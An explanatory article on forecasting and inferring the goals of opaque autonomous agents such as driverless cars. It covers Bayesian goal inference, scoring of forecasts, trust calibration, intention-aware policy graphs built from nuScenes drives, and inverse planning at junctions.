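# Predicting what opaque autonomous agents will do next, and when that supports trust

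## What it means to predict an opaque agent from part of its behaviour

Predicting an opaque agent means forecasting what it will do next by watching how it acts, without being able to see how it decides. People often do this with strangers and animals. Driverless cars have made it a problem for engineers and regulators too, because pedestrians, passengers and other drivers now share roads with machines whose decisions they can judge only from the outside.

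Suppose a driverless car slows as it approaches a crossing, and three people use the same few seconds of braking to predict different things. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb needs to know whether the car will stop. The passenger wonders whether it will brake hard, or whether he has arrived. An auditor who watches the recording a month later cares less about this crossing than about the next thousand, and wants to know whether the same car would slow for someone in dark clothes in the rain.

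In this field, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. The state is the situation at a given moment (the car's position and speed, the pedestrian, the lights), and an action is what the agent does in that state, such as braking or steering. A policy is the rule, possibly a random one, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, from the start of a drive to its end. The observer is whoever makes the forecast, and usually works with a partial action sequence, a stretch of behaviour shorter than the whole. The term covers both the two seconds of braking the pedestrian has already seen and the next three seconds she wants to predict.

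*Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (Gimenez-Abalos et al., 2024) gives two reasons an agent can be opaque. Its policy may be private, or it may be too complex to understand, as with a deep neural network trained by trial and error. Both can be true of a driverless car. Publishing the car's code would give outsiders access to the policy but do little to help them understand it.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys methods by which one program predicts another. In general, a model of an agent is a function that takes some of the observed history and returns a prediction of some property, such as the agent's next action, its goal, or its class of behaviour ("aggressive", say). If the property is the next action, the model estimates P(a | H), the probability that the agent takes action a after history H. A very simple agent reacts only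 to the latest observation, so the observer can ignore everything earlier. With most agents, earlier history also matters, and if the observer doesn't know which parts are relevant, her predictions can be very unreliable. The agent's policy may also change while she observes it, because the agent learns or because its software is updated, as a car's can be overnight.

### Goals, forecasts and explanations

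"What is that car doing?" can be a question about its goal, its next move or its reasons. Recognising the goal means working out what the agent's behaviour is aimed at, such as giving way to a pedestrian or pulling over to let a passenger out. Forecasting means saying what it will do over the next few steps, for instance that the car will be stationary in three seconds, just short of the line. Explaining means giving the reason for something it has already done, which auditors often want.

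An observer can easily succeed at one of predicting an agent's next action, inferring its goal and explaining its past behaviour while failing at another. The pedestrian may correctly predict that the car will stop before the crossing but wrongly think it is yielding to her, when it is dropping off a passenger and may pull away while she is in front of it. She can also predict without considering goals at all. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that count how often an agent took each action in each kind of situation and use the frequencies as predictions. Knowing the goal may still leave the next action uncertain, since a car heading for the station could take either lane. Explanation is the easiest of the three to fake, because an observer can find a goal that fits almost any stretch of driving once it is over, and that driving cannot contradict an explanation chosen to fit it.

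Robotics researchers draw a related distinction between legible and predictable movement. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) describes legible movement as distinctive enough to reveal the robot's goal, and predictable movement as matching what people expect once they know the goal. For example, a car that brakes early and obviously is legible because people can see that it is giving way. A late, smooth stop may be entirely predictable to an engineer who knows that the car is giving way, but alarming to a pedestrian at the kerb who doesn't.

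### The argument that intentions are the key

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues think that observers of opaque agents should try to infer the agents' goals. They argue that where AI systems affect people's lives, users need to be able to predict and comprehend them, or they will have no good basis for trust. If an observer has access to a policy she can understand, explaining an action should be simple, but if the agent is opaque, she has to infer its reasons from its behaviour. They think an intention is most worth inferring, by which they mean an active and persistent goal that the agent has committed to and that guides its actions. An intention connects smaller actions. For example, braking lightly, drifting to the right and indicating all make sense as parts of pulling over, so someone who has seen two of them can expect the third. The paper therefore calls inferring intentions "crucial in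 achieving trustworthiness" and gives the example of autonomous driving, where it can help people anticipate partial trajectories.

They also treat intentions as a way to check an agent's values. A car that doesn't slow down enough in a busy area appears to an observer to put speed before safety, and people who use that street have reason to find out whether it does.

The paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues for all this but reports no experiments. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge a central gap in the argument, which is that recognising an opaque agent's intentions from observation alone is still an open problem. They are uncertain whether it can be solved. Many of the methods they review need information that an outside observer lacks, such as the agent's plans or an explicit model of its decision process. A few use only observation and have had some success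 in controlled games. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) later proposed their own method, which builds a graph from recorded behaviour.

Knowing an agent's intentions plausibly helps an observer anticipate its actions. The frequencies of past actions cover only situations the observer has seen, and Albrecht and Stone note that it can be hard to generalise from an agent's actions without knowing its preferences. A goal also applies in new situations, so a car that aims to give way to pedestrians should do so even at a crossing where nobody has filmed it.

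"Crucial" is harder to defend. An observer could come to rely on a car because of its long record of safe stops, without having an opinion about its intentions. Inferring those intentions also changes only the observer. As *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out, a user's ability to evaluate an AI agent doesn't make the agent more accurate or reliable; at best, it helps people use the agent better.

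### Ascribing goals without claiming a mind

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues agree that AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions, but want to ascribe them anyway. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard defence of doing so.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one traces the electricity through the circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one follows the program and assumes that it runs as written. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, in which one works out the most rational move, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make it. Dennett calls a system intentional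 if one can predict it by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has them. The choice of stance is pragmatic, so the computer's opponent and its repairman can take different stances without contradicting each other.

In a later essay, *True Believers* (1981), Dennett sets out the method in steps. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. At the crossing, the pedestrian is in plain view, so the car ought to have registered her. Its purpose is to finish the trip without hitting anyone, so the observer predicts that it will stop. Dennett also makes a much stronger claim in the essay, that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in volume is a believer in the fullest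 sense. Forecasting cars doesn't depend on that claim. Dennett applies the strategy to thermostats, apple trees and lightning, and a reader who doubts that a thermostat has beliefs can still use the 1971 method without accepting the 1981 claim. An attributed intention, in the modest sense, is a goal that an observer ascribes to an agent because it helps to predict the agent's behaviour, with no claim about the agent's inner life.

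Dennett stresses that intentional predictions are "precarious", because they assume that the observer attributes the right goals and information to the agent and that the designers did their job well. If dirt on a sensor hides the pedestrian, an observer using this method still predicts that the car will stop, but it drives on. On Dennett's account, an observer can predict malfunctions only from the physical stance. This limits the method, since malfunctions and design flaws are a large part of what the pedestrian and the auditor worry about.

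### Weighing goals with Bayes' rule

Dennett's recipe goes from a goal to an action. The pedestrian has to go in the other direction as well, from the braking she has seen to the goals that might account for it, and several goals might. Bayes' rule is the usual way to weigh them. She starts with a prior, the probability of each goal before the car did anything. For each goal she asks how probable the observed actions would be if that were the goal. She multiplies the two numbers and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

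P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

Here P(actions) is the sum of the products on the top line over all the goals on her list.

In an example with invented numbers, she starts by giving 60% to "giving way", 10% to "pulling over" and 30% to "driving on". The car then brakes gently, which has a probability of 0.5 if it is giving way, 0.5 if it is pulling over and 0.1 if it is driving on. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.30, 0.05 and 0.03, which rescale to about 79%, 13% and 8%. She can now be 92% sure that the car will stop, but only 79% sure that it is giving way. Gentle braking is equally likely under giving way and pulling over, so the odds between them remain six to one. Next, the car signals and drifts towards the kerb, which has a probability of 0.8 if it is pulling over and 0.02 otherwise. The probability of pulling over rises to 86%,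 and that of giving way falls to 13%. To forecast what the car will do next, she weights what it would do under each goal by that goal's probability.

A common way to set P(actions | goal) is to assume that the agent is roughly efficient. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, use a "noisy rational" rule of this sort, in which the probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost. A single parameter sets how steeply it falls. When the parameter is zero, every plan is equally likely and the observer learns nothing from watching the agent. When it is high, even a small detour is strong evidence that the agent has a different goal. They use the rule to model a person who holds several candidate models of an AI agent and shifts her confidence among them as she watches it act.

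Bayes' rule divides probability only among the goals on the list, so the probabilities add up to one even if the true goal is missing. Albrecht and Stone warn of a closely related problem when an observer weighs known types of agent. If the true type is missing, they note, the predictions can be wrong without the observer's probabilities showing it. If the car is slowing because of a fault, and "fault" isn't on the pedestrian's list, she may become more and more confident that it is giving way.

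### Scoring a forecast

The obvious score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that come true. It has to be measured on data the forecaster hasn't used, since anyone can fit a rule to drives she has already seen. It also has to be compared with a baseline. If cars stop for nine in ten pedestrians at this crossing, someone who always says "it will stop" is right 90% of the time but misses every case in which the car doesn't stop.

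A test on unseen data can still be poor evidence of how an agent will behave in later use. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) lists three conditions for a test to count as such evidence: the data must represent the process they came from, that process must not have changed much since, and the measure must capture what the user cares about. A self-driving car's record on dry afternoons, for example, does not show how it will behave around a pedestrian on a wet night. The difference between the situations in which an observer has watched an agent and those in which she must predict it is called distribution shift.

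Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Calibration matters because people act on the probabilities. A pedestrian who steps out ten times, each time on a calibrated forecast of 90% that the car will stop, should expect about one car not to stop. But calibration isn't enough by itself, because if 90% of cars stop, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving 90% for every car, without distinguishing the cars that will stop from those that won't.

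Lead time, the interval between the forecast and the event, also matters. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so a correct warning half a second ahead arrives when the car is about seven metres away. Forecasting tends to get easier as the observer sees more of the action sequence, so an accuracy figure means little without knowing how much she had seen and how far ahead she was predicting. A method that is right 95% of the time half a second ahead may be worse for a pedestrian than one that is right 80% of the time four seconds ahead.

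### Why a predictable car may not deserve trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude: a person expects an agent to further her goals, although she is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. Relying on the machine is a behaviour, and it may or may not follow. People can have too much of the attitude or too little. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned; the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. At the other end, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. (Lee and See call trust "calibrated" if it matches what the machine can do, which is a different use of the word from the forecaster's.)

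They also sort the information on which people base trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They count predictability as part of performance, along with reliability and ability.

Jacovi and colleagues add that trust is always trust in some contract, explicit or implied, such as "this car gives way at crossings". A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and trust is warranted if that capability causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the system worse or better, and measuring their trust again. If a passenger trusts the car because its screen looks good, damaging the car's ability to detect pedestrians would not change his trust. His trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the car is excellent.

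Trust can be at the right level without being warranted. Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate if the probability a person assigns to the agent keeping the contract equals the true probability. The passenger with the handsome screen could meet that standard by luck. Trust is warranted when the way the agent will actually behave justifies relying on it, and this trust should weaken when the agent gets worse.

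Suppose a car runs every stop sign. An observer who has watched it for a day can forecast what it will do at the next sign with perfect accuracy, perfect calibration and as much lead time as she likes, but it still isn't safe to step out in front of the car. Jacovi and colleagues warn that successful anticipation doesn't show that trust is warranted. The forecast is useful because it supports what they call warranted distrust, which is distrust that comes from the system's real inability to keep the contract. It gives pedestrians a reason to stay on the kerb and the regulator a reason to take the car off the road.

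An agent can also be hard to predict in detail and still do what people rely on it to do. A car that always gives way to pedestrians might vary how hard it brakes and where it stops. Its position three seconds from now would be hard to forecast, but it would keep the only contract the pedestrian cares about, which is to give way. A forecaster assessing safety has to predict whether the car will keep that contract in the conditions where people will depend on it, and a good score for predicting positions doesn't establish that.

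## A graph of intentions built from a test vehicle's recorded drives

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, who argue that intentions are the key to trusting opaque agents, have also proposed a way to find them, called an intention-aware policy graph. An observer records an agent's behaviour, counts what it did in each kind of situation, and uses the counts to calculate how likely it is to achieve each goal on a list she has drawn up. She doesn't need the agent's code or its reward function (the score that a learning agent trains to maximise), and she doesn't have to assume that the agent acts efficiently, as she would in inverse planning. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025), Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues applied the method to 830 short drives through Boston and Singapore.

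### From driving to a graph

A car's raw state consists of its position, heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle, together with everything around it. The same combination almost never occurs twice, so to count how often states occur, an observer must first replace the raw data with predicates. These are short descriptions with only a few possible values, such as "velocity: slow" or "crosswalk nearby: yes". Moments with the same predicate values then count as the same state.

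Montese and colleagues use eleven predicates. Five describe the car's speed, steering, position relative to its lane, progress along the lane and next turn. The other six record whether a stop area, crosswalk, traffic light, pedestrian, two-wheeler or other object is ahead. In the thesis behind the study, *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Montese (2024) sets the threshold for "high" speed at 8.3 metres a second, or about 30 km/h. The actions are equally coarse: idling, going straight, accelerating, braking, turning left or right, and combinations such as accelerating while turning right.

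Next, for every state s, the observer counts how often the agent took each action a and ended up in each state s', and divides by the number of visits to s. This gives P(s', a | s), the probability that the agent in state s takes action a and ends up in s'. The states become the nodes of a graph, and the probabilities go on the edges between them.

Using too few predicates puts very different situations in the same node, which makes the agent look more erratic than it is, while using too many leaves most nodes with only a handful of visits, so their probabilities are unreliable. Montese's first attempts, all built from the same drives, had between 475 and 2,555 states.

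The method also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) state this assumption, the Markov property, in *Policy Graphs and Intention*. It lets the observer join the first half of one drive to the second half of another if both pass through the same state. It fails when something outside the predicates matters, such as how long a car has already waited at a stop sign. Montese's early graphs left out waiting time and gave a car waiting at a clear stop sign a 25.6% probability of moving off. When she added a predicate for waiting time and counted only cars that had already waited, the probability rose to 35.5%. She suspects that cross-traffic, which the predicates still omit, explains much of the remaining hesitation.

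### Computing an intention

The observer now lists the goals she suspects the agent has. Each goal, called a desire, is defined by a region of states, S_d, and an action, a_d, that fulfils the desire there. For the desire to let a pedestrian cross, the region is every state in which the car is moving with a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead, and the action is braking or stopping.

The intention value I_d(s) is the probability that the agent, starting from state s, will reach the region and take the action. To find it, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end that way:

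I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum runs over every path p from s to a state in S_d, and P(p) is the product of the edge probabilities along the path. Each path ends the first time the agent fulfils the desire. Otherwise the sum would be the expected number of times the agent fulfils it, which can exceed one. Leaving aside the final action, this is the probability of reaching a given set of states, a standard quantity in the theory of random processes. Monitors that forecast rule violations use the same calculation.

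For example, a car approaches a stop line. In state A it is some distance away and moving fast, and in state B it is close and slow. From A, it brakes into B with probability 0.6 and otherwise drives past the line. In B, it stops with probability 0.8, creeps forward but stays in B with probability 0.1, and drives past with probability 0.1. The desire is to stop at the line, so the region contains only B and the action is stopping.

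From B, the car can stop at once (0.8), creep once and then stop (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), creep twice and then stop (0.008), and so on. These probabilities add up to 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.889. From A, the car has to reach B first, so the value is 0.6 × 0.889 = 0.533.

Because the car can creep any number of times, there are infinitely many paths, and a computer can't list them all. The algorithm instead works backwards from the region. It gives B the probability of stopping immediately, 0.8, and then passes a share of that to every state that leads to B. A gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. B also leads to itself by creeping, so it gets another 0.08. Passing on that 0.08 adds 0.048 to A and 0.008 to B. The algorithm drops amounts below a cut-off, usually 0.0001. Here the totals are 0.8888 for B and 0.5333 for A, very close to the exact answers.

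A low value is a poor basis for claiming that the agent intends something, so the observer sets a commitment threshold, C, and attributes an intention only in states where the value reaches it. At C = 0.5, she attributes the intention to stop in both A and B, but at C = 0.6 only in B. A lower threshold lets her explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of her explanations will be wrong.

An intention value is the probability that the car will do a certain thing, whereas Bayes' rule gave the pedestrian at the crossing the probability that the car had a certain goal. Her probabilities for the different goals added up to one, but the intention values for different desires needn't, since a car can keep its lane now and turn left later. The formula also has no deadline, so she can't tell from a high value whether the car will act in one second or in ten.

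Every intention value comes from the counts. In this method, "the car intends to stop" means that it has usually gone on to stop from states like this one. One reason for inferring goals was that they might apply in situations nobody had observed, but an intention defined this way applies only where there are recorded frequencies. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that the graph can't support reasoning about actions the agent never took while they were watching. For an unfamiliar state, the observer can use the most similar one on record (the state that differs in the fewest predicates), but she has to hope that the difference doesn't matter.

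### "What", "why" and "how"

Once the graph has intention values, the observer can query it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues phrase these queries as questions to the agent, although the agent plays no part in answering them.

Asking "What do you intend to do in state s?" returns every desire whose value is at least C. In state A, the answer is "stop at the line (0.533)".

"Why would you take action a in state s?" returns the desires that the action helps to fulfil. For each attributed intention, the algorithm takes the average value after the action and subtracts the value before it:

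Σ P(s' | a, s) × I_d(s') − I_d(s)

Braking in A takes the car to B, which raises the value by 0.889 − 0.533 = 0.356, so the algorithm's answer is that the car brakes in order to stop. If the value doesn't rise on average, the action may still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket. In that case the algorithm reports the chance of an increase and how large it would be. An action that helps with none of the listed desires counts as unintentional, even if it serves a desire the observer left off the list.

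The answer to "How do you plan to fulfil the desire from state s?" is a forecast. The algorithm repeatedly picks the next state with the highest intention value and records the action that leads there, until it reaches the region. The output is a partial sequence of actions, with the expected change in state at each step. From A, the sequence is "brake, then stop".

This is the most favourable route to the goal, which isn't always what the agent is likely to do. In the example, the car brakes and then stops without creeping on only 48% of its approaches, and on 40% it drives straight past. A second version of the algorithm draws each next step at random using the recorded frequencies, and counts a run as a success once it reaches a state where the agent could fulfil the desire. From A, 60% of runs would succeed, because that is how often the car brakes into B, although it doesn't always stop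 there. For a pedestrian deciding whether to step off the kerb, the intention value itself, 53%, would be more useful than the plan.

The same gap appears in Overcooked, the video game on which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method. Two agents share a kitchen and earn points by delivering onion soup. In one state, an agent holding a dish stands in front of a finished pot. The graph gives its intention to deliver soup as 0.505, just above the threshold, and "how" returns four actions: interact with the pot, go right, go down, and interact with the counter. About half the time, the agent gave up on delivering and let its partner do it.

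### The nuScenes study

The driving data come from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 scenes that the company Motional recorded with a sensor-laden Renault Zoe. Each scene lasts about twenty seconds and has forty frames, two per second. Montese and colleagues kept the 830 scenes with usable annotations, steering data and position measurements. They listed safe desires, such as keeping to the lane, changing lane, turning, and slowing for stop signs and pedestrians, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring them. At C = 0.5, they obtained these figures:

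| Desire | Share of time attributed | Expected fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Approach a stop sign properly (daytime) | 2.6% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign (daytime) | 3.6% | 90.1% |

The shares of states with safe and unsafe desires add up to more than the share with any desire, so some states must have both. In nearly all the states with an unsafe intention, the car also had a safe one. For instance, a car can keep to its lane while ignoring a stop sign. An auditor who looked only at the most prominent intention could miss the unsafe one.

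Montese and colleagues take the figure of 83.6% for pedestrians at a crosswalk to mean that the car fails to slow or stop in the other 16.4% of cases. They suggest innocent reasons: the person may have been in another lane, or may have been a construction worker or police officer directing traffic. The graph can't distinguish these cases, because its predicate records only that someone is on the drivable area ahead. The method rarely attributed an intention to ignore pedestrians, but when it did, expected fulfilment was 85.5% at medium or high speed and 78.9% at low speed.

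During the day, the car spent more time in states where it was likely to ignore a stop sign than in states where it was likely to brake for one. Montese and colleagues attribute the failures to brake to "rolling" stops, in which the car checks for traffic without properly slowing. A regulator would want to know about this, and the method detected it without access to the car's controls.

At night, both stop-sign intentions fall to zero. Montese and colleagues offer three possible explanations: weaknesses in the car's vision, mislabelled signs, or night drives through areas without stop signs. The definitions make the first unlikely. Both desires apply to the same states, those in which the car is moving near a stop sign with no traffic light, and together they cover every action the car could take there, so at least one must have a value of 0.5 or more in any such state. The stop signs also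 come from the map, not the car's cameras, so a car that couldn't see them in the dark would be recorded as ignoring them. Both values can be zero only if the night graph contains essentially no moments of driving near a mapped stop sign, so the graph gives no basis for predicting how this car behaves at stop signs after dark.

The study is also unclear about who was driving. It calls the Zoe an autonomous vehicle, and the suggestion about its vision makes sense only if software was in control, but it also refers to "the driver". Montese's thesis lists psychological condition and calm or aggressive style among what affects driving, and attributes rolling stops to drivers' habits. If a person was driving, the graph still describes an opaque agent, since nobody can inspect a driver's policy either, but the results aren't evidence about self-driving software.

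### What the 92% measures

Montese and colleagues' headline result of 92% is the expected fulfilment, an average of intention values weighted by how much time the car spends in each state. The average includes only states whose intention value passes the threshold. It does not measure how often the method predicts the car correctly. At a threshold of C = 0.5, expected fulfilment can't fall below 50%, however badly the graph would do on a new drive.

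In the stop-line example, expected fulfilment depends heavily on the threshold C. If 1,000 approaches begin in A, the car passes through B about 667 times, counting each creep as another visit. At C = 0.5, both states qualify and expected fulfilment is 68%. Raising C to 0.6 excludes A and increases expected fulfilment to 89%, although the car drives exactly as before.

The same effect appears at real stop signs. In Montese's thesis, the car braked or stopped only 45.2% of the time when it was moving near a stop sign with no traffic light. The later study's 83.6% covers only the states from which braking was already likely. The comparison is rough because the two graphs use somewhat different predicates. Someone waiting to cross at that junction needs the 45.2% figure, because she can't choose to meet the car only when it is likely to brake.

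Small counts probably push the figures up further. The 830 drives contain about 33,000 frames, an average of 13 per state in the most detailed of Montese's early graphs. Common states account for far more than 13 frames each, so many others must appear only once or twice. If the car passed through a state once and then braked, the graph gives braking a probability of 100% there. States whose probabilities are high by chance are also the most likely to clear the threshold.

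Montese and colleagues also tried several sets of predicates and optimised them for the metrics they report. Montese's thesis shows how much such tuning can raise the figures. With her first predicates and desires, she could attribute an intention about 32% of the time, with expected fulfilment of 84%. After she redesigned both, the figures were 81.2% and 95.2% on the same drives. Some of the improvement was real, since her first version had, for example, treated parked cars and people on the pavement as obstacles to avoid. Finding out how much was real would require testing on new drives.

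One predicate, "next intersection", would be unavailable to anyone making a live forecast. It records whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight at the next junction, and Montese fills it in from what the car did there, copying the answer back to the earlier frames. That is reasonable when explaining a finished drive, but a pedestrian at the junction doesn't have that information, and it is often what she is trying to predict.

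A baseline forecast that the car will stay in its lane would do well on these drives without any graph. Montese cites an estimate that 73.9% of nuScenes scenarios are straightforward driving, and lane keeping is by far the most frequently attributed intention. The car can fulfil it by going straight, accelerating or braking, so almost any action except turning counts.

The thesis describes a test on unseen drives, but for a different measure. Montese builds a graph from some of the scenes and uses it to calculate the probability of the actions and state changes in the rest, assigning a tiny probability, such as 0.00001, to anything absent from the graph. She uses this to examine how well the graph carries over to poor visibility. Her definition of the intention figures involves no such split. The 2025 study describes no held-out test, and the abstract of a parallel conference paper, *Intention-aware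 policy graphs for explainable autonomous driving* (Montese, Giménez Ábalos and colleagues, 2025), mentions none either. A simple test would be to build the graph from half the drives and check whether intentions with a value of 0.9 are fulfilled nine times out of ten in the other half.

The thesis also reports a more direct measure of how predictable the car's next action was. In the most detailed early graph, knowing the current state left an average uncertainty of 1.30 bits about the action, roughly equivalent to a choice among two or three equally likely options. Ten actions were available, so the graph narrows the possibilities considerably, but the next action remains far from certain. This figure, too, comes from the drives used to build the graph.

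### The car that braked

Montese and colleagues look closely at one drive, scene 1084. The car joins a main road and starts moving left into another lane. As it is finishing, a second vehicle unexpectedly cuts in from the far left without signalling. The car brakes almost to a halt, the other vehicle hesitates too, and the car then completes its lane change and drives on.

Three seconds before the near-halt, the graph gives lane keeping a value of 0.993. For how the car will keep its lane, the graph lists "brake, accelerate or go straight", since any of these would count as lane keeping. The forecast is almost certainly right, but it doesn't tell passengers whether to brace themselves.

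At the critical moment, the car is moving slowly on top of a lane divider. The highest value is now 0.589, for changing lane to the right, and the "how" query returns a one-step plan to accelerate while turning right. Instead, the car brakes and then, according to the study, finishes the lane change to the left that it had begun. So the graph predicted the wrong next action and, as far as the description shows, the wrong goal.

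The "why" query does little to help. Braking had a 20% chance of raising the intention to change lane to the left, and only by 0.008. Montese and colleagues call this negligible and suggest that the braking served a desire missing from their list, such as avoiding an obstacle or stopping in an emergency. They are very likely right, but they could see what was missing only because they already knew what the car had done. The pedestrian who left "fault" off her list of goals had the same problem.

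Adding collision avoidance to the list would presumably fix the explanation of this scene. It might also improve the forecast of the next one, if the recordings contain enough near-collisions to count. Forecasts matter most in near-collisions, but twenty-second clips of mostly uneventful driving may well contain too few of them.

The scene also shows the method's most useful application, which is finding errors in the data. The intention to move left appeared on the graph after the manoeuvre had begun. Montese and colleagues traced the delay to the nuScenes map, which omits a stretch of lane divider that exists on the real road. An auditor could find errors like that even with a graph that forecasts poorly, because she only needs a disagreement with the recording that she can investigate. Whether such explanations affect anyone's trust is still untested, and Montese and colleagues leave a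 study with non-expert users to future work.

### Wanting to and being able to

A high intention value can mean that the agent is set on a goal, or that the goal is easy to reach from its current state. These can't be told apart from the value alone, because each edge probability multiplies the probability that the agent chooses an action, P(a | s), by the probability that the action leads to the next state, P(s' | s, a).

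In one Overcooked kitchen, an agent depended on its partner to pass onions over a counter and spent 80% of its time waiting for them. The value of its intention to cook was close to zero while it waited and rose sharply when an onion arrived. The rise reflected a new opportunity to cook, since the agent's policy had not changed.

In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) acknowledges that the measure mixes desirability with feasibility. To address this, she describes ongoing work to calculate a second number, the potential intention. This is the highest intention value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire, while the world responded as before.

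Suppose that the car in the stop-line example is on a dry road, where braking in A always takes it to B. It could stop every time, so its potential intention in A is 1, and its actual intention value of 0.533 means that it often doesn't stop when it could. A second car, on ice, always brakes in A but slides past the line 40% of the time, and in B it behaves like the first. Its intention value in A is also 0.533, but its potential intention is 0.6, so it is doing nearly as well as it can. A regulator would treat these two cars very differently, but couldn't tell them apart from the intention value alone.

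Potential intention doesn't cover goals that the agent would reach whether it tried or not. Another measure, the intention quotient, deals with these by including the lowest value the agent could attain if it did its best to avoid the outcome:

intention quotient = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both cars could drive past the line, so their lowest value is 0. The quotient is 0.533 for the car on the dry road and 0.889 for the one on ice. Suppose a third car also has a value of 0.533, but a queue of traffic forces it to stop half the time whatever it does. Its lowest value is 0.5 and its highest is 1, so its quotient is only 0.067, because the queue causes most of its stops. When the highest and lowest values are close together, the agent has little influence over the outcome, and the quotient means little. When they are equal, the quotient is undefined.

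Both remedies depend on knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but a graph of recorded behaviour shows only what the agent did. The nuScenes data also have no action labels, so Montese inferred each action from the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle in the following frame. If the driver had braked on ice and the car had slid on at the same speed, the graph would have recorded the action as going straight. Separating what a driver tried to do from what the road allowed would require a record of the driver's commands, such as the pressure on the brake pedal.

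## Inferring a car's goal at a junction by inverse planning

A policy graph can forecast an agent only from states in which someone has recorded it. Inverse planning relies instead on the assumption that the agent is roughly efficient. The observer works out the best way to reach each goal the agent might have, then finds the goal for which the agent's behaviour so far looks most efficient. In engineering, the observer is usually a self-driving car, so the opaque agents here are usually the drivers around it.

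### The cost of a detour

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed the method in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) as an account of how people understand each other. They showed 16 people animations of an "alien" crossing a simple maze with three marked goals, paused each animation partway and asked where the alien was going. Some mazes had a gap in the middle wall. If the alien walked round the wall anyway, viewers thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that had a shorter route through the gap.

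The judgments of a model that made this calculation correlated with the viewers' at 0.97 when the model allowed the alien to change its goal on the way, and at 0.82 when the goal was fixed. A crude rule based only on the alien's last move reached 0.96, so the full calculation added little in most of these mazes. It helped when the last move was ambiguous but the earlier path was clear. These correlations measure agreement with the viewers, who may have been wrong about the alien's goal.

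In *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), Ramírez and Geffner used ordinary planning software for the same task. Such software takes a goal and searches for an efficient sequence of actions that achieves it. They kept a goal as a candidate only if an optimal plan for it included the observed actions, so one wasted step could eliminate the true goal. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), they instead made a goal less likely, without ruling it out, as the observed behaviour became a more inefficient way to reach it. In one of their examples, an agent crosses a grid to one of six goals by a path that isn't optimal for any of them. The 2009 method would have rejected all six, but the 2010 method settles on the right one by the eleventh step.

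For cars, engineers use a version that scores each goal G like this:

P(O | G) ∝ exp(−β × [c(G, O) − c(G)])

Here O is the observed behaviour, c(G) is the cost of the best route to G, and c(G, O) is the cost of the best route to G that starts with the observed behaviour. The difference, c(G, O) − c(G), is the extra cost of that behaviour if G is the driver's goal. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly the observer counts this extra cost as evidence against G.

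Suppose a car slows down before a junction. From past traffic, the observer assigns a prior of 0.7 to going straight on and 0.3 to turning right. Slowing delays the car by 3 seconds if it is going straight, but by only 0.5 seconds if it is turning right, since it would have slowed down for the turn anyway. With β = 1, the scores are exp(−3) = 0.050 and exp(−0.5) = 0.607. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.035 and 0.182, so the probability of a right turn is 0.182 / 0.217, or about 0.84.

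That answer depends heavily on β. At β = 0 the observer ignores the slowing and stays at 30%. The same two seconds of braking raise her estimate to 60% at β = 0.5 and to 98% at β = 2. The right value also depends on the units, because a β of 1 per second is a β of 60 per minute.

Ramírez and Geffner instead compare, for each goal, the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't. For example, an agent on a grid can't move diagonally, and its first step is up. One goal is directly above it and the others are above and to either side. The step fits a best plan for every goal, so the formula for cars can't distinguish them. But only the goal directly above has no equally good plan without that first step, so Ramírez and Geffner's version gives it a higher probability. In the junction example, their version would give the right turn a probability of about 0.77,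 if the best plan for each goal involves no such slowing.

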